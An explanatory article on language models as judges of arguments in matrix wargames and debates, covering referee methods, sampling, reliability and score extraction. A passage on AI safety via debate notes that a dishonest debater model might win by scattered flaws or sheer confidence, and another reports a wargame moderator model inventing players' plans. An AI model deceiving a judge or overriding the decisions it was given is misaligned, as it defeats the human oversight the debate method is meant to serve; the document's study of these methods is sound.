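# Language models as judges of argument plausibility, and how consistent they are

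## Games and debates where arguments are judged without an answer key

People increasingly use language models to judge arguments. A person or program gives the model an argument, and the model returns a score, a probability or the name of a winner. Researchers call the model, together with its prompt and settings, a judge, and each of its decisions is a ruling. Anyone can check a ruling when the task has a known answer, such as a sum. Questions such as whether a blockade would hold or a minister would resign have no answer key, so the judge has to estimate plausibility, meaning how likely a claim is to be true or an action is to succeed, given the reasons offered and the known situation.

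Wargames, which model a conflict through players' decisions, raise this problem constantly. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues reviewed 100 works on language models in wargames. In the more open-ended games, they write, players state their moves in ordinary language and adjudicators propose the outcomes. People refereed such games for generations before language models could, and they argued a good deal about how to do it.

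### One turn of a matrix game

In a matrix game, players propose actions and argue why they would succeed, and a referee sets the odds. (The name has nothing to do with the payoff tables of game theory.) Wargame Developments (2019), a group of mostly British wargame designers, gives an example from the Peninsular War. A player announces a forced march to Madrid, with the intended result that the troops arrive. The player argues that the weather is fair, the troops rested before setting out, and the commander knows the route. If it is February and the army has just fought a hard battle, the other players point this out, and the first two reasons no longer hold. The referee weighs the remaining arguments and sets a chance of success, and someone rolls a die to decide the outcome. If the march succeeds, the army stays in Madrid until another successful argument moves it.

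An argument's chance of success can depend heavily on how the referee weighs the reasons for and against it. *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020), by a British major who has run matrix games since 1988, describes a scheme from hobby play in which the player rolls two six-sided dice and needs seven or more. Each strong reason adds one to the roll and each strong objection subtracts one. If the referee accepts only the commander's knowledge of the route as a reason, and counts the season and the tired troops as two objections, the net modifier is minus one. The player then needs an eight, and the chance of success is 42 per cent. If another referee treats "tired men in winter" as a single objection, the modifier is zero and the chance rises to 58 per cent, even though the argument and the facts are the same.

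The matrix game comes from Chris Engle, an American psychiatric social worker according to wargaming.info's *Engle Matrix Games*. Engle wanted a player to be able to role-play an entire country, including its culture and view of itself, and thought earlier designs failed to capture this because they put a number on everything. The "matrix" was a list of cue words, such as "Morale" and "Supply Lines", from which players built their arguments. Wargame Developments dates the game's publication to 1992, but Bob Cordery, who ran some of the first British matrix games, records in Wargaming Miscellany's *28 years later* (2016) that Engle sketched it in a hobby newsletter in May 1988 and published a more practical version that July. In the July version, the two players argue over whose account of an event is better, and the referee decides only if they cannot settle it quickly.

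Cordery found that players could do without the cue words after a couple of turns, but that the structure of action, result and reasons was harder to drop. Balagan's *Proposed Argument Format for Engle Matrix Games* describes a game in which players often stated only the action and not the benefit they wanted from it. When they gave reasons, they did not always base them on the briefing or on earlier events. A referee can still set odds for an argument like that, but has to rely almost entirely on their own judgment.

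### Ways to settle an opposed argument

Mouat lists five ways to judge arguments. An umpire can rule alone, which lets the organisers keep outcomes in line with research or doctrine but can make the game feel scripted. The players can talk until they agree, though even professionals may take a long time and still disagree. Experts can decide, but Mouat reserves this for technical questions, such as whether a type of hacking attack is possible, and cites evidence that role-play predicts the outcomes of conflicts between groups of people better than experts do. The fourth way is weighted probability, the dice-and-modifiers scheme described above.

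The fifth is estimative probability, which Mouat recommends for high-level policy and analytical games. After the arguments, each participant picks a card with the odds that seem right, without discussion, and everyone reveals their cards at once. The facilitator combines the estimates into one figure and rolls percentage dice against it. In 2020 Mouat preferred the mode or the median to the mean, mainly because they require less arithmetic. A later version of the guide, cited in Epstein (2026), *Thumb on the scale*, uses the median for groups under about twenty, to limit the effect of outliers. If five people answer 10, 50, 70, 70 and 70 per cent, the median is 70 but the mean is 54, mostly because of the person who answered 10, who may be eccentric or trying to sabotage the player.

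Keeping the votes secret matters as much as taking the median. Mouat justifies the method with research on the wisdom of crowds, which works when people hold different information and judge independently. Too much discussion beforehand can make a group less intelligent. Mouat concedes that competitive players vote for themselves, so the facilitator may have to stop them from rating their own arguments.

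Two sources on human refereeing describe the difficulty of getting people to state a probability. Jones points out in *Expressing Uncertainty* that the odds in a matrix game depend on how well players express or hide their own uncertainty. Mouat notes in the slides *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* that English has no adjective most people take to mean a 30 per cent chance. People also perceive "a 70 per cent chance of success" differently from "a 30 per cent chance of failure", so Mouat advises facilitators to pick one phrasing and keep to it.

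### How much freedom a referee should have

Kriegsspiel, the Prussian staff wargame of 1824, kept the opposing players apart while an umpire resolved their moves by strict rules. General von Müffling, chief of the Prussian General Staff, recommended it to the whole army that year, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook*. Epstein describes the umpire's procedure as using tables and dice to resolve matchups such as a cannon against a line of infantry. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, says the original tables gave fixed expected losses without dice, but the 1824 rules did use dice.

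By the 1870s many umpires had put the tables aside because they were too slow. In "free" Kriegsspiel the umpire decided what would happen from a sense of the military probabilities. Wargame Developments defends this method against hobbyists who distrust it because it is subjective and nobody can repeat it. It argues that a rulebook also rests on the whims of its writer, who is not in the room, and that a list of probabilities for every conceivable situation is less realistic than a look at the actual one. OpAnalytics' *Adjudication* makes a similar point about numerical strength ratings, which move some of the judgement from the adjudicator to the game's designer.

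That is a fair reply to the charge of subjectivity, but it doesn't address the complaint about repeatability. Even an arbitrary rule gives the same result every time, while a model's judgment may vary.

Both kinds of refereeing survive, along with a compromise, and the US Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* has names for all three. In Epstein's account of its definitions:

- **Rigid** adjudication takes results from rules, data and procedures that the designers fixed in advance.
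- **Semi-rigid** adjudication starts from the rigid result, which the lead adjudicator may modify or overrule.
- **Free** adjudication rests on the adjudicators' professional judgement and experience.

Turnitsa compares rigid, free and semi-rigid adjudication. Rigid systems are fast and need no referee, but they cannot handle situations their designers did not foresee. Free adjudication can handle them, but it takes more time and labour and is subject to the referees' biases. Semi-rigid adjudication, a compromise between the two, can be even slower because the staff must run the system and also think about its output.

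NATO's wargaming handbook puts matrix games towards the less rigid end of this scale, next to free Kriegsspiel, but they can also be judged more rigidly. *Beyond the Matrix* (2023) presents *Contested*, a British government game, as essentially a matrix game with rigid adjudication. The game's designers wanted the range of possible outcomes to be consistent from one game to the next, so the demand for consistency also arose in games played by people without language models.

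Epstein classes the usual setup for model judges, in which the prompt contains a scoring guide and the model picks the score, as closest to free adjudication. The type of adjudication seems to affect consistency. In Epstein's experiment, judges that ruled freely changed more of their outcomes on a second run than judges that could only adjust a figure from a rulebook.

### The referee as a player

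Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that common adjudication methods give unreliable results when a game explores a novel problem for which there is little experience or data, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict. One main cause, in this account, is the false assumption that adjudicators are impartial controllers, when they are dominant players.

Players learn the state of the game from the referee's rulings and choose their actions accordingly. Each ruling also becomes a premise of later arguments. Once the referee rules that an army is in Madrid, everyone has to take that as given. In a game with seven players, each player chooses one action a turn, while the referee rules on all seven. A referee with a mild, sincere belief that bold moves fail will therefore shape the story more than any player, and nobody will record that belief, because the designers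 didn't list the referee as a player. Epstein reports that Downes-Martin's remedy is to treat adjudicators as players and analyse their behaviour in the same way.

*War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports Pete Pellegrino's warning that if you concentrate on adjudicated results at the expense of player decisions, you have "got your eye on the wrong ball". If a game is meant to show how officers reason under pressure, an odd ruling in turn two may do little harm and may even teach them something. But the officers' decisions can't be fully separated from the rulings, because what they decide in turn three responds to the ruling in turn two. Pellegrino's argument also doesn't apply when the rulings are themselves the product, as they are when a model judge grades another model's work.

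The referee's power also depends on the procedure. Estimative probability divides it among the participants, while free adjudication by one judge leaves it all with that judge. If the same model referees a thousand games, any leanings it has will affect all of them.

### Two kinds of debate

Debates also produce rulings on arguments, and two sorts matter here because their rulings mean different things.

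In competitive debate, teams argue for or against a motion, usually on a side they did not choose. Human adjudicators decide which team argued better, not whether the motion is true. They try to set aside their own opinions and specialist knowledge and compare the cases as the speakers made them. In many formats, a point that nobody answers stands, even if any expert could have refuted it. So the side arguing for a motion can win in one room and lose in another without either set of adjudicators making a mistake.

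Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate between models in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model defend opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. Training then rewards the model for winning. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. A judge who couldn't check a long argument in full might still be able to check the one step that the opponent says is false.

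This kind of debate may fail if a dishonest debater can build a case whose flaws are too scattered for the honest debater to point out in the time allowed. It may also fail if a debater can win the judge over by other means, such as sheer confidence. Researchers can test the method by using questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. How often judges pick the right side varies with the task and the models, but the right side is clearly defined in these tests, unlike in competitive debate.

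### Plausible, persuasive, well made, true

"How good is this argument?" is several questions, which can have different answers. One example comes from Cordery's game *Save Gordon!*, about the British attempt to rescue General Gordon, whom the Mahdi's forces besieged in Khartoum in 1884. A Mahdist player argued that the failure of a Home Rule Bill for Ireland had brought down the British government, and that the new government had ordered a withdrawal from the Sudan. The umpire took this argument seriously. The British players defeated it with counterarguments, but doing so used up their turn.

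The argument's plausibility depends on every step happening. If a referee gives the government a one in four chance of falling in this way, and a new government a one in two chance of withdrawing, the whole sequence has a one in eight chance. The detail about Home Rule makes it less likely, since a government can fall for many other reasons.

**Persuasiveness** is an argument's effect on an actual audience, and the same detail increases it. The detail gives the story a cause that British players will recognise, because a defeat over Home Rule brought down Gladstone's government in 1886. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate a detailed story as more probable than the same story without the detail, although added detail can never make a story more likely. A referee who rules on how convincing an argument feels will make this error systematically.

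**Argument quality** is how well someone has built the case. Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues divide it into three dimensions in a 2017 taxonomy that later work on automatic scoring often uses. Logical quality is whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and enough to support the conclusion. The Mahdist argument is middling on this dimension because a change of government is relevant to a withdrawal but hardly enough to bring one about. Rhetorical quality is how well the presentation suits the audience, and the argument does well on it. Dialectical quality is whether the argument helps to settle the dispute, which includes dealing with the objections one would expect. The argument does badly on this dimension because the Conservatives, the likely successors, had been attacking Gladstone for doing too little to help Gordon, and the player didn't address this.

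The argument's premises were false, because no Home Rule Bill had failed when Khartoum fell in January 1885. The first one failed in June 1886. But Britain did pull most of its troops out of the Sudan in 1885, so the conclusion more or less came true.

A matrix-game referee needs to judge how plausible an argument is at that point in the game. Competitive debate rewards something close to persuasiveness to an idealised, fair-minded listener, while debate between models is meant to find the truth. A prompt that asks a judge to rate an argument's "strength" from one to ten does not specify which of these to rate. Human referees face the same ambiguity. When Cordery remarked that historically based arguments tend to do better, a reader asked whether that meant arguments that agree with the popular version of history or with the umpire's.

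### Sampling and temperature

A model judge writes its ruling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. The process repeats for each new token.

Suppose a model acting as a judge is about to write its score, and it gives "7" a probability of 60 per cent and "6" a probability of 40 per cent. If it is run many times from that point, it will write "7" about three times in five. The temperature setting makes this choice more or less random. The software in effect raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, 0.5 makes the split 69 to 31, and 2 makes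 it 55 to 45. As the temperature approaches zero, the model writes "7" practically every time. This makes the judge more consistent, but it does not make "7" a better answer, and it hides how close the model was to undecided.

Runs can also diverge before the last token, because many judges write out their reasoning first. In Epstein's experiment, rulings by the model Claude Opus 5 averaged about 3,000 tokens or more. If an early random draw leads the judge to mention the tired troops before the good road, it can end up giving different reasons and therefore different odds.

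### Reliability and validity

A matrix game with a model judge has two sources of chance. The die is included to represent risk, while the variation in the judge's odds is unintended. If a judge gives the same argument odds of 50 per cent on half its runs and 90 per cent on the other half, the action succeeds 70 per cent of the time over many games. A judge that always gave 70 per cent would produce the same average, so the average doesn't reveal the variation. It does show when two rulings are applied to the same roll of a hundred-sided die, where a roll at or below the odds means success. The two rulings differ half the time, and when they do, the outcome changes if the roll is between 51 and 90. The outcome therefore changes in 20 per cent of cases. A change in outcome caused by a new ruling on the same argument is called a flip.

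Flips are a failure of reliability, the extent to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. A judge can be reliable without being valid. For example, it could answer "50 per cent" to every argument, which is perfectly consistent but useless as a guide to plausibility, or it could consistently rate persuasiveness when it is supposed to rate plausibility.

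Suppose the outcome can only be success or failure, and one of these is correct for each argument and roll. Whenever two runs disagree, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 16 per cent of cases, the judge's average error rate over the two runs is at least 8 per cent. Low reliability therefore guarantees some error, but a highly reliable judge can still be wrong often. As Epstein puts it, "Stable is not the same as right", because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

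Reliability is also much easier to measure than validity, because it only requires running the judge again. Measuring validity requires something outside the judge to compare its rulings with, which is hard to find in a matrix game because events such as the march to Madrid never take place. Even if the march did take place and failed, that would not refute a ruling that it had a 70 per cent chance of success, since an action with that chance fails three times in ten.

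## How a model turns an argument into a score

A model judge produces only text. To use that text to decide, for example, whether an army reaches Madrid, someone has to choose what the judge reads, what question it answers, what form the answer takes, and how to convert the answer into a success or a failure. Each of these choices can change the outcome, even with the same model and argument.

### What the judge is shown

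A human umpire has usually been in the room since the morning. A model judge starts each ruling with only its training and its prompt, which is the text the software sends it. Epstein ran the experiment on an exercise engine from the Long Game Project, a consultancy that Epstein founded. Its judges receive:

- the scenario brief
- the standard of evidence in force, meaning what the characters in the game accept as proof
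- the player's action and claimed odds, with reasons for and against and any established facts
- the state of the game's resources
- the judge's own earlier rulings in that game

The judge has less information than a human umpire would. If the brief for the Peninsular War game omits that it is February, and no opponent brings it up, the judge can't count the winter against the march. The earlier rulings help the judge stay consistent with what has already happened.

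*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes a simpler approach, used in Snow Globe, an early system for automating open-ended wargames. The software keeps a "history", an ordered list of everything the players and the moderator have written, and includes it in each prompt. A designer can also give each player a separate, incomplete history, so that a general doesn't learn of an ambush before it happens.

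A test can give the model a summary instead of a full record. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tests models as referees of a horror role-playing game. The model reads a short account of the session, including the characters' abilities and surroundings, followed by one statement from a player. A summary keeps the prompt short, but whoever writes it makes some of the referee's judgments in advance by deciding which facts matter.

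### What the judge is asked

The *Call of Cthulhu* test covers only whether an action needs a dice roll or simply happens. People can usually agree on the answer, so the researchers can mark the model right or wrong, which is rarely possible in matrix games.

Snow Globe's moderator, which is also a model, has a much broader task. After the players state their plans, it is told to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" of the next month. It writes a story without assigning odds or rolling dice. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to produce events that no player had ordered, such as riots.

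When the adjudication went wrong, the model most often repeated text from move to move or wrote a story that departed from the players' plans, usually because it had invented new plans. Hogan and Brennen argue that a model that never invented anything would be worse, because adjudication requires invention. That is true of events such as a riot, but when the model invents a player's order, it takes away the decision that the game is supposed to examine. Snow Globe dates from 2024, and the small model they recommended could run on a gaming laptop, so these faults may be rarer with current models.

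Someone can still get odds from a story by running the game many times and counting the endings. Hogan and Brennen did this with a crisis between two fictional countries, playing each combination of leaders 20 times. War broke out in 1 game when both leaders had instructions to avoid war, in 4 when only one did, and in 14 when neither did. They warn against trusting the raw frequencies. The model also wrote new plans for the leaders in every game, so the counts reflect variation in both the players' choices and the refereeing.

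The US Army War College has used models more cautiously. Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield (2025), in the college's online journal *War Room*, describe a three-day exercise about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Each turn, student teams handed in plans, usually five to ten pages long. The teaching staff uploaded these to a model that already had the scenario book, the course material and each team's private instructions. They told it to prioritize this material over anything from the internet, find where the two plans clashed, and recommend an outcome.

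The staff deliberately gave the model no criteria for its recommendation. It compared the plans on how they balanced risk against decisiveness, how well they combined different kinds of forces, and how they handled allies. Spahr and colleagues note that these criteria generally match the curriculum, as expected, since the curriculum was in the prompt. Another model might have chosen other criteria. The seminars used several commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, so two teams with the same plan may not have been judged by the same standard. That will matter more if the college extends the exercise to all 400 students in 24 seminars, as it hopes to.

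When the plans led to large-scale combat, the staff decided the result and the model filled in the losses, such as about 70 per cent of two amphibious brigades in a failed landing. The staff also corrected invented details and changed some outcomes to give the students particular problems to solve. The faculty considered the exercise a success, but the staff changed so much that it provides little evidence of how good the model's own rulings were.

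*From Strategy to Code* (2025), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, describes a three-phase trial on 28 November 2025 in which models ran more of the game. In the first phase, AI played and refereed an entire wargame alone, producing a coherent story but making critical procedural errors. People joined in for the second phase and found the AI good at teaching the rules but less accurate at carrying them out. In the third, the staff supplied the rules in structured formats, and both rule compliance and the clarity of the rulings improved significantly, though the centre gives no figures. The staff also had more practice by then, so the formats may not explain all of the improvement. Following the rules is also a different skill from judging plausibility.

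### A score on a scale

The simplest way to get a number from a judge is to ask for a score, say from one to ten. The score is easy to read, but a seven has no fixed meaning unless the prompt defines it. The designer also has to choose the range. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that the best range changed with the judge and the dataset, so a scale that worked in one project may not work in the next.

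Models also tend to reuse the same few scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100. Pairs of answers received identical scores 67 per cent of the time. With four answers to choose from, at least two shared the top score in 99 per cent of cases. A judge like this can separate good arguments from bad ones but is not much help in choosing between two good ones.

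### An average over the possible scores

Some of these ties appear only because the software keeps the written score and throws away the probabilities behind it. Suppose that a judge is about to write its score, and the model gives 6 a probability of 0.1, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.4. The single likeliest score is 7. The average, with each score weighted by its probability, is

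(0.1 × 6) + (0.5 × 7) + (0.4 × 8) = 7.3

If a second argument gets the same three scores with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, its most likely score is also 7, but its average is 6.7. Using the average therefore separates two arguments that tie on their most likely score.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared taking a model's likeliest score with averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. They used pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already picked the better one. Across four models and several kinds of task and prompt, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored answers on a nine-point scale, its likeliest scores tied on 17 per cent of one set of pairs, and the better answer had the higher average in 72 per cent of those ties. On a 99-point scale, ties rose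 to 20 per cent. These models are old now, but Liu and colleagues also found in 2026 that using the probabilities usually beats taking a single score.

The same idea works for a yes-or-no verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 0.45 and "no" has 0.15, the result is 0.75. This is the model's probability of writing "yes" rather than "no", which may differ from the chance that the march succeeds.

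The main practical obstacle is that the method needs the model's probabilities, which not every provider supplies. *Auditing the Judge* mentions a commercial service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a ten-point scale but can leave out some scores on a hundred-point one. The probabilities of the scores may also add up to less than one, since the model might write something other than a score. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier methods could produce inaccurate scores in this case. If the scores 6, 7 and 8 have probabilities of 0.08, 0.40 and 0.32, the weighted sum is only 5.84. Dividing by their total probability of 0.8 gives 7.3.

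When Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o explain its reasoning before scoring single answers, the spread of its probabilities fell by more than half. The explanation largely determines the score, so the average is close to the most likely score and doesn't show how much the score would change with different reasoning. In their tests, averaging usually worked better without the explanation. That may not hold for newer models, which their developers train to reason at length.

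An average can also be a score that the judge would almost never give. If the probability is split evenly between 3 and 9, the average is 6. Such a split might occur because the argument's plausibility depends on an uncertain fact, such as whether a bridge is still standing. A referee would then do better to check that fact than to rely on the average.

### A choice between two arguments

Many prompts show the judge two arguments and ask which is better, because debates need a winner and a direct comparison avoids tied scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 also compared answers directly, including 3,662 pairs it had scored equally although one answer was better by the study's reference standard. It chose one answer in 97.9 per cent of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5 per cent.

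A judge will also pick a side when the two arguments are about equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two smaller OpenAI models scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale, and the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points. Neither model scored one set of answers significantly higher than the other. When they had to choose, both models still picked winners, and many of those winners changed when the researchers repeated the question. The verdict "A is better" doesn't show whether A is far ahead or the judge is close to guessing, and it can also depend on which argument comes first.

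Scores and choices from the same judge can contradict each other. Wang, Song and colleagues found conflicts on 23 per cent of pairs when the judge was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They also counted a conflict when the judge gave two answers the same score but preferred one of them, so some of the conflicts are probably due only to their coarse five-point scale.

They also looked for inconsistent choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. About 15 per cent of the small groups of answers they checked contained an inconsistency. Most of these involved ties, where the judge called A and B equal, and B and C equal, but preferred A to C. This may not be a mistake, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

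### From choices to strengths

With more than two arguments, someone has to combine the choices into a ranking. Counting wins is the obvious method, but it flatters an argument that happened to face weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, allows for this by giving each argument a strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

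If argument A has a strength of 3 and argument B has a strength of 1, A should win 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent, of its comparisons with B. An argument with a strength of 2 would beat B 67 per cent of the time and A 40 per cent of the time. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 30 and 10 would give the same 75 per cent. A program finds the strengths by searching for the values that make the judge's actual choices most probable.

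A single score per argument can't represent circular preferences. If a judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the best fit gives all three arguments the same strength and predicts a 50% chance of either argument winning each comparison, even though the judge made the same choice every time it saw a given pair. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) cites several studies in which models made circular choices, and notes that there may be no coherent ranking in such cases.

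Bradley-Terry strengths also describe the judge's preferences between arguments, not the likelihood of events. If two arguments have strengths of 3 and 1, the judge should prefer the first three times in four, but this does not mean that the march has a 75 per cent chance of reaching Madrid. The preferred argument may still be for a hopeless plan, so a matrix-game referee who has only a ranking still needs some way of setting the odds.

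### Twelve models compare arguments

In May 2026, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin applied this method to real arguments in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*. They used 1,271 short arguments on 20 topics from an online debate portal, which people had already compared in 13,952 pairs for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. They prompted twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, to judge the same pairs. For each dimension, they asked which argument was stronger (for example, "logically stronger") and allowed only the answers "A", "B" or "Tie".

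The researchers tried three prompts: the bare question, the question with three worked examples, and the question with a list of criteria and an instruction to think step by step. The third prompt still allowed only a one-word answer, so the models could not write out their reasoning. Each model judged every pair three times at a temperature of 1. The majority answer became the pair's label, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the labels into a ranking.

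Llama-70B with examples came closest to the human judgments, giving the same label on 53 per cent of pairs. Random answers would have matched 36 per cent, and answering "A" every time would have matched about 47 per cent. The model's ranking of the arguments correlated with the human ranking at about 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the disagreement comes from ties, which made up about 16 per cent of the human labels and about 2 per cent of the model's.

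Ocampo and colleagues call the agreement moderate, citing a Cohen's kappa of 0.493. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so guessing should score about 0. But in their results, random answers score 0.29 and always answering "A" scores 0.43, so the 0.493 can't be interpreted in the usual way. Applying the standard formula to the label shares in the paper gives a kappa of roughly 0.2, which most researchers would call slight or fair.

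It is also unclear how high a good judge could have scored. The human labels came from online crowd workers, not experts, and only one worker judged each pair, so there is no way to tell from this data how often two people would have agreed. A score of 53 per cent is good if they would have agreed on 60 per cent of pairs, but poor if they would have agreed on 90 per cent. Newer generations of models have also overtaken the ones tested.

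The paper's summary reports different labels in at most 7.75 per cent of cases, but this counts only the pairs on which three runs gave three different answers ("A", "B" and "Tie"). The figure comes from the least stable set-up, Mistral-22B with examples, which gave the same answer in all three runs on only 35 per cent of pairs. Of the 36 combinations of model and prompt, 17, including Llama-70B with examples, gave the same answer in all three runs on every pair. This is surprising at a temperature of 1, where even a small chance of a different answer should produce a few changes over thousands of pairs. The software may have reused the same sequence of random numbers in each run, in which case the repeats would not test consistency.

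Taken at face value, the results show that a judge can be reliable without being valid. When given the list of criteria, Mistral-7B never changed a label between runs. But it labelled 92 per cent of the pairs a tie on logical quality, and across the three dimensions its labels matched people's on only 22 per cent of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

### A stated probability

For a matrix game, asking the judge for the chance of success as a percentage is more direct. A percentage has a definite meaning, and a referee can roll dice against it. However, a judge that gives a 70 per cent chance of success may not give a 30 per cent chance of failure when someone asks for that instead. The figure may also be inaccurate, and checking its accuracy requires many rulings with known outcomes.

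People can also confuse the odds with the judge's confidence in them. A judge may be very confident that an action has a 50 per cent chance, as with a coin toss. Epstein therefore had the judges on a panel report their confidence separately, on a scale from 0 to 1, and treated anything below 0.4 as "not sure". Across 1,511 rulings, the lowest confidence was 0.56 and the average was 0.76, so no ruling counted as "not sure".

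### From a ruling to a die roll

The Long Game Project's published rule shows how stated odds and a list of reasons become an outcome. A player states the odds, and the rule converts them into a difficulty, which is the number that a 20-sided die has to reach:

Difficulty = round((100 − stated per cent) / 5) + 1

Suppose the player in the Peninsular War claims a 60 per cent chance for the march to Madrid. The difficulty is 40/5 + 1 = 9. Twelve faces of a 20-sided die show 9 or more, so here the rule reproduces the player's 60 per cent.

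The player gives three reasons why the march should succeed: the weather is fair, the troops are rested and the commander knows the route. An opponent raises one objection. The rule subtracts the number of objections from the number of reasons and adds the difference, here 2, to the roll. The march now succeeds on a roll of 7 or more, which covers 14 of the die's 20 faces, a 70 per cent chance.

Each extra reason is worth five percentage points, up to three reasons either way, and the players' resources can add or subtract more. The rule uses no language model and counts reasons without weighing them, so a trivial reason is worth as much as a decisive one. It also starts from the player's own estimate, so claiming a higher chance raises the result. In Epstein's data, the players claimed an average chance of 58.5 per cent and the rule gave them 74.3 per cent. The difficulty only reproduces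 the players' claim, so the extra 16 points must come from the modifiers.

When a model replaces the rulebook, it sets its own difficulty and modifier and returns them in a format that a program can read. The figure to compare between judges is the implied probability, which is the chance of success that the two numbers give together. In one case from Epstein's experiment, one judge set a difficulty of 17 with a modifier of 9, and another set a difficulty of 11 with a modifier of 3. Under both rulings the action succeeds on a roll of 8 or more, so both judges gave it a 65 per cent chance.

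Epstein gives an example of a ruling that differed. A player claimed a 60 per cent chance, and the rulebook set a difficulty of 9 with a modifier of 2, as in the march to Madrid. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to set its own numbers for the same action, chose a difficulty of 12 and no modifier, which implies a 45 per cent chance. The roll was 10, so the action succeeded under the rulebook's numbers and failed under Gemini's.

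## Generating counterarguments and weighing them

The Long Game Project's rule subtracts objections from reasons, so the odds depend partly on who supplies the objections. In a matrix game, the other players supply them. When one person plays alone, or models play every side, a designer can ask a model for objections instead. A model can write as many objections to any plan as requested, so the referee needs a way to decide how much each should count.

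### Three ways to attack an argument

*Kazhdyy Gorod*, an introductory matrix game about unrest in a fictional ex-Soviet city, has an example in which the police chief wants to break up a protest in the Old Industrial Zone. Three of the chief's reasons are:

- The officers are experienced and not afraid of unarmed protesters.
- Light armoured vehicles let the police gather near the protest quickly.
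- The zone is away from the crowded parts of the city, so the protesters have less room to hide and more room to disperse.

Argumentation theory distinguishes three kinds of attack on a case like this:

- **Undermining** denies a premise. The protesters are not really unarmed, because the zone is full of pipes and lumps of concrete.
- **Undercutting** accepts the premises but denies that they support the conclusion. Open ground does give the crowd room to disperse, but it also gives the crowd room to regroup.
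- **Rebutting** argues directly for the opposite conclusion. Crowds in other cities have held out against the police, so this one will too.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) uses these three types to prompt models that debate questions such as whether free will exists. ("Defeasible" means able to be defeated by better reasons.) The prompt lists 27 strategies, grouped by type, such as disputing the reliability of evidence, pointing out a word that changes its meaning, or giving a counterexample. The challenger must name the type and strategy of each attack.

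Even with the full list in the prompt, the models rarely rebutted. In the main experiment, each debater made about 25 challenges per debate, of which roughly 15 were undermining, eight or nine undercutting and only one rebutting. The mix was different in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026), which compared how models and politicians defend themselves against attacks on character. The politicians mixed logical rebuttals with attacks on their attackers' character, while the models kept to logic and overused undercutting. A designer who wants all three kinds of objection should probably ask for each separately.

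### Prompts and evidence

The simplest method is to have one model argue both sides. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a devil's-advocate prompt for forecasting, in which the model first makes the strongest case for a high probability and is then told to "Attack every argument you just made". Another prompt in the paper has the model name cruxes, which are uncertain factual questions that would divide good forecasters, and leave out trivial ones. For the police chief, a crux might be whether the officers will use force against their own neighbours. A referee can look for the answer in the game's briefing, whereas a vague complaint that the plan is risky is harder to check.

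Other designs use a dialogue or debate. In one prompt from *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), the model writes a dialogue and then gives a probability based on the arguments in it. An essay-scoring system in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) assigns the two sides to separate agents. An advocate describes only the essay's strengths on one criterion, and a skeptic reads this description and attacks it, but neither may assign a score.

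A model without sources has to draw its objections from its training and the prompt, and it may invent facts. In *ConQRet*, Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2025) had their system search for evidence first. A keyword search finds documents on a controversial topic, and GPT-4o-mini ranks them, placing higher those that support the side it has to argue. The model then writes a set of conclusions with premises for each, following three examples by experts.

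They tested the search on 30 topics from a debate website, counting a document as a hit if the website cited it for the side in question. Instructing the model to favour the "pro" side raised the share of hits in the top ten documents from 19 per cent with keywords alone to 33 per cent. The equivalent instruction for the "con" side raised it only from 25 to 29 per cent, and a general instruction to rank by relevance did just as well. Some of the other documents may have been useful too, since the website doesn't cite every relevant source. But the results suggest that telling the model which side to favour is not enough to find evidence against a proposal.

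In a matrix game, the briefing and the record of earlier turns are probably the most useful material to search. If the model must cite a passage for each objection, the referee can check each one in seconds.

### Six objections to the police chief

Suppose a model returns six objections to the chief's plan, and a referee checks each for relevance, duplication and factual support.

| Objection | Kind of attack | Does it survive? |
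|---|---|---|
| The protesters can pick up pipes and lumps of concrete | Undermining | Yes, although the armoured vehicles give the police some protection |
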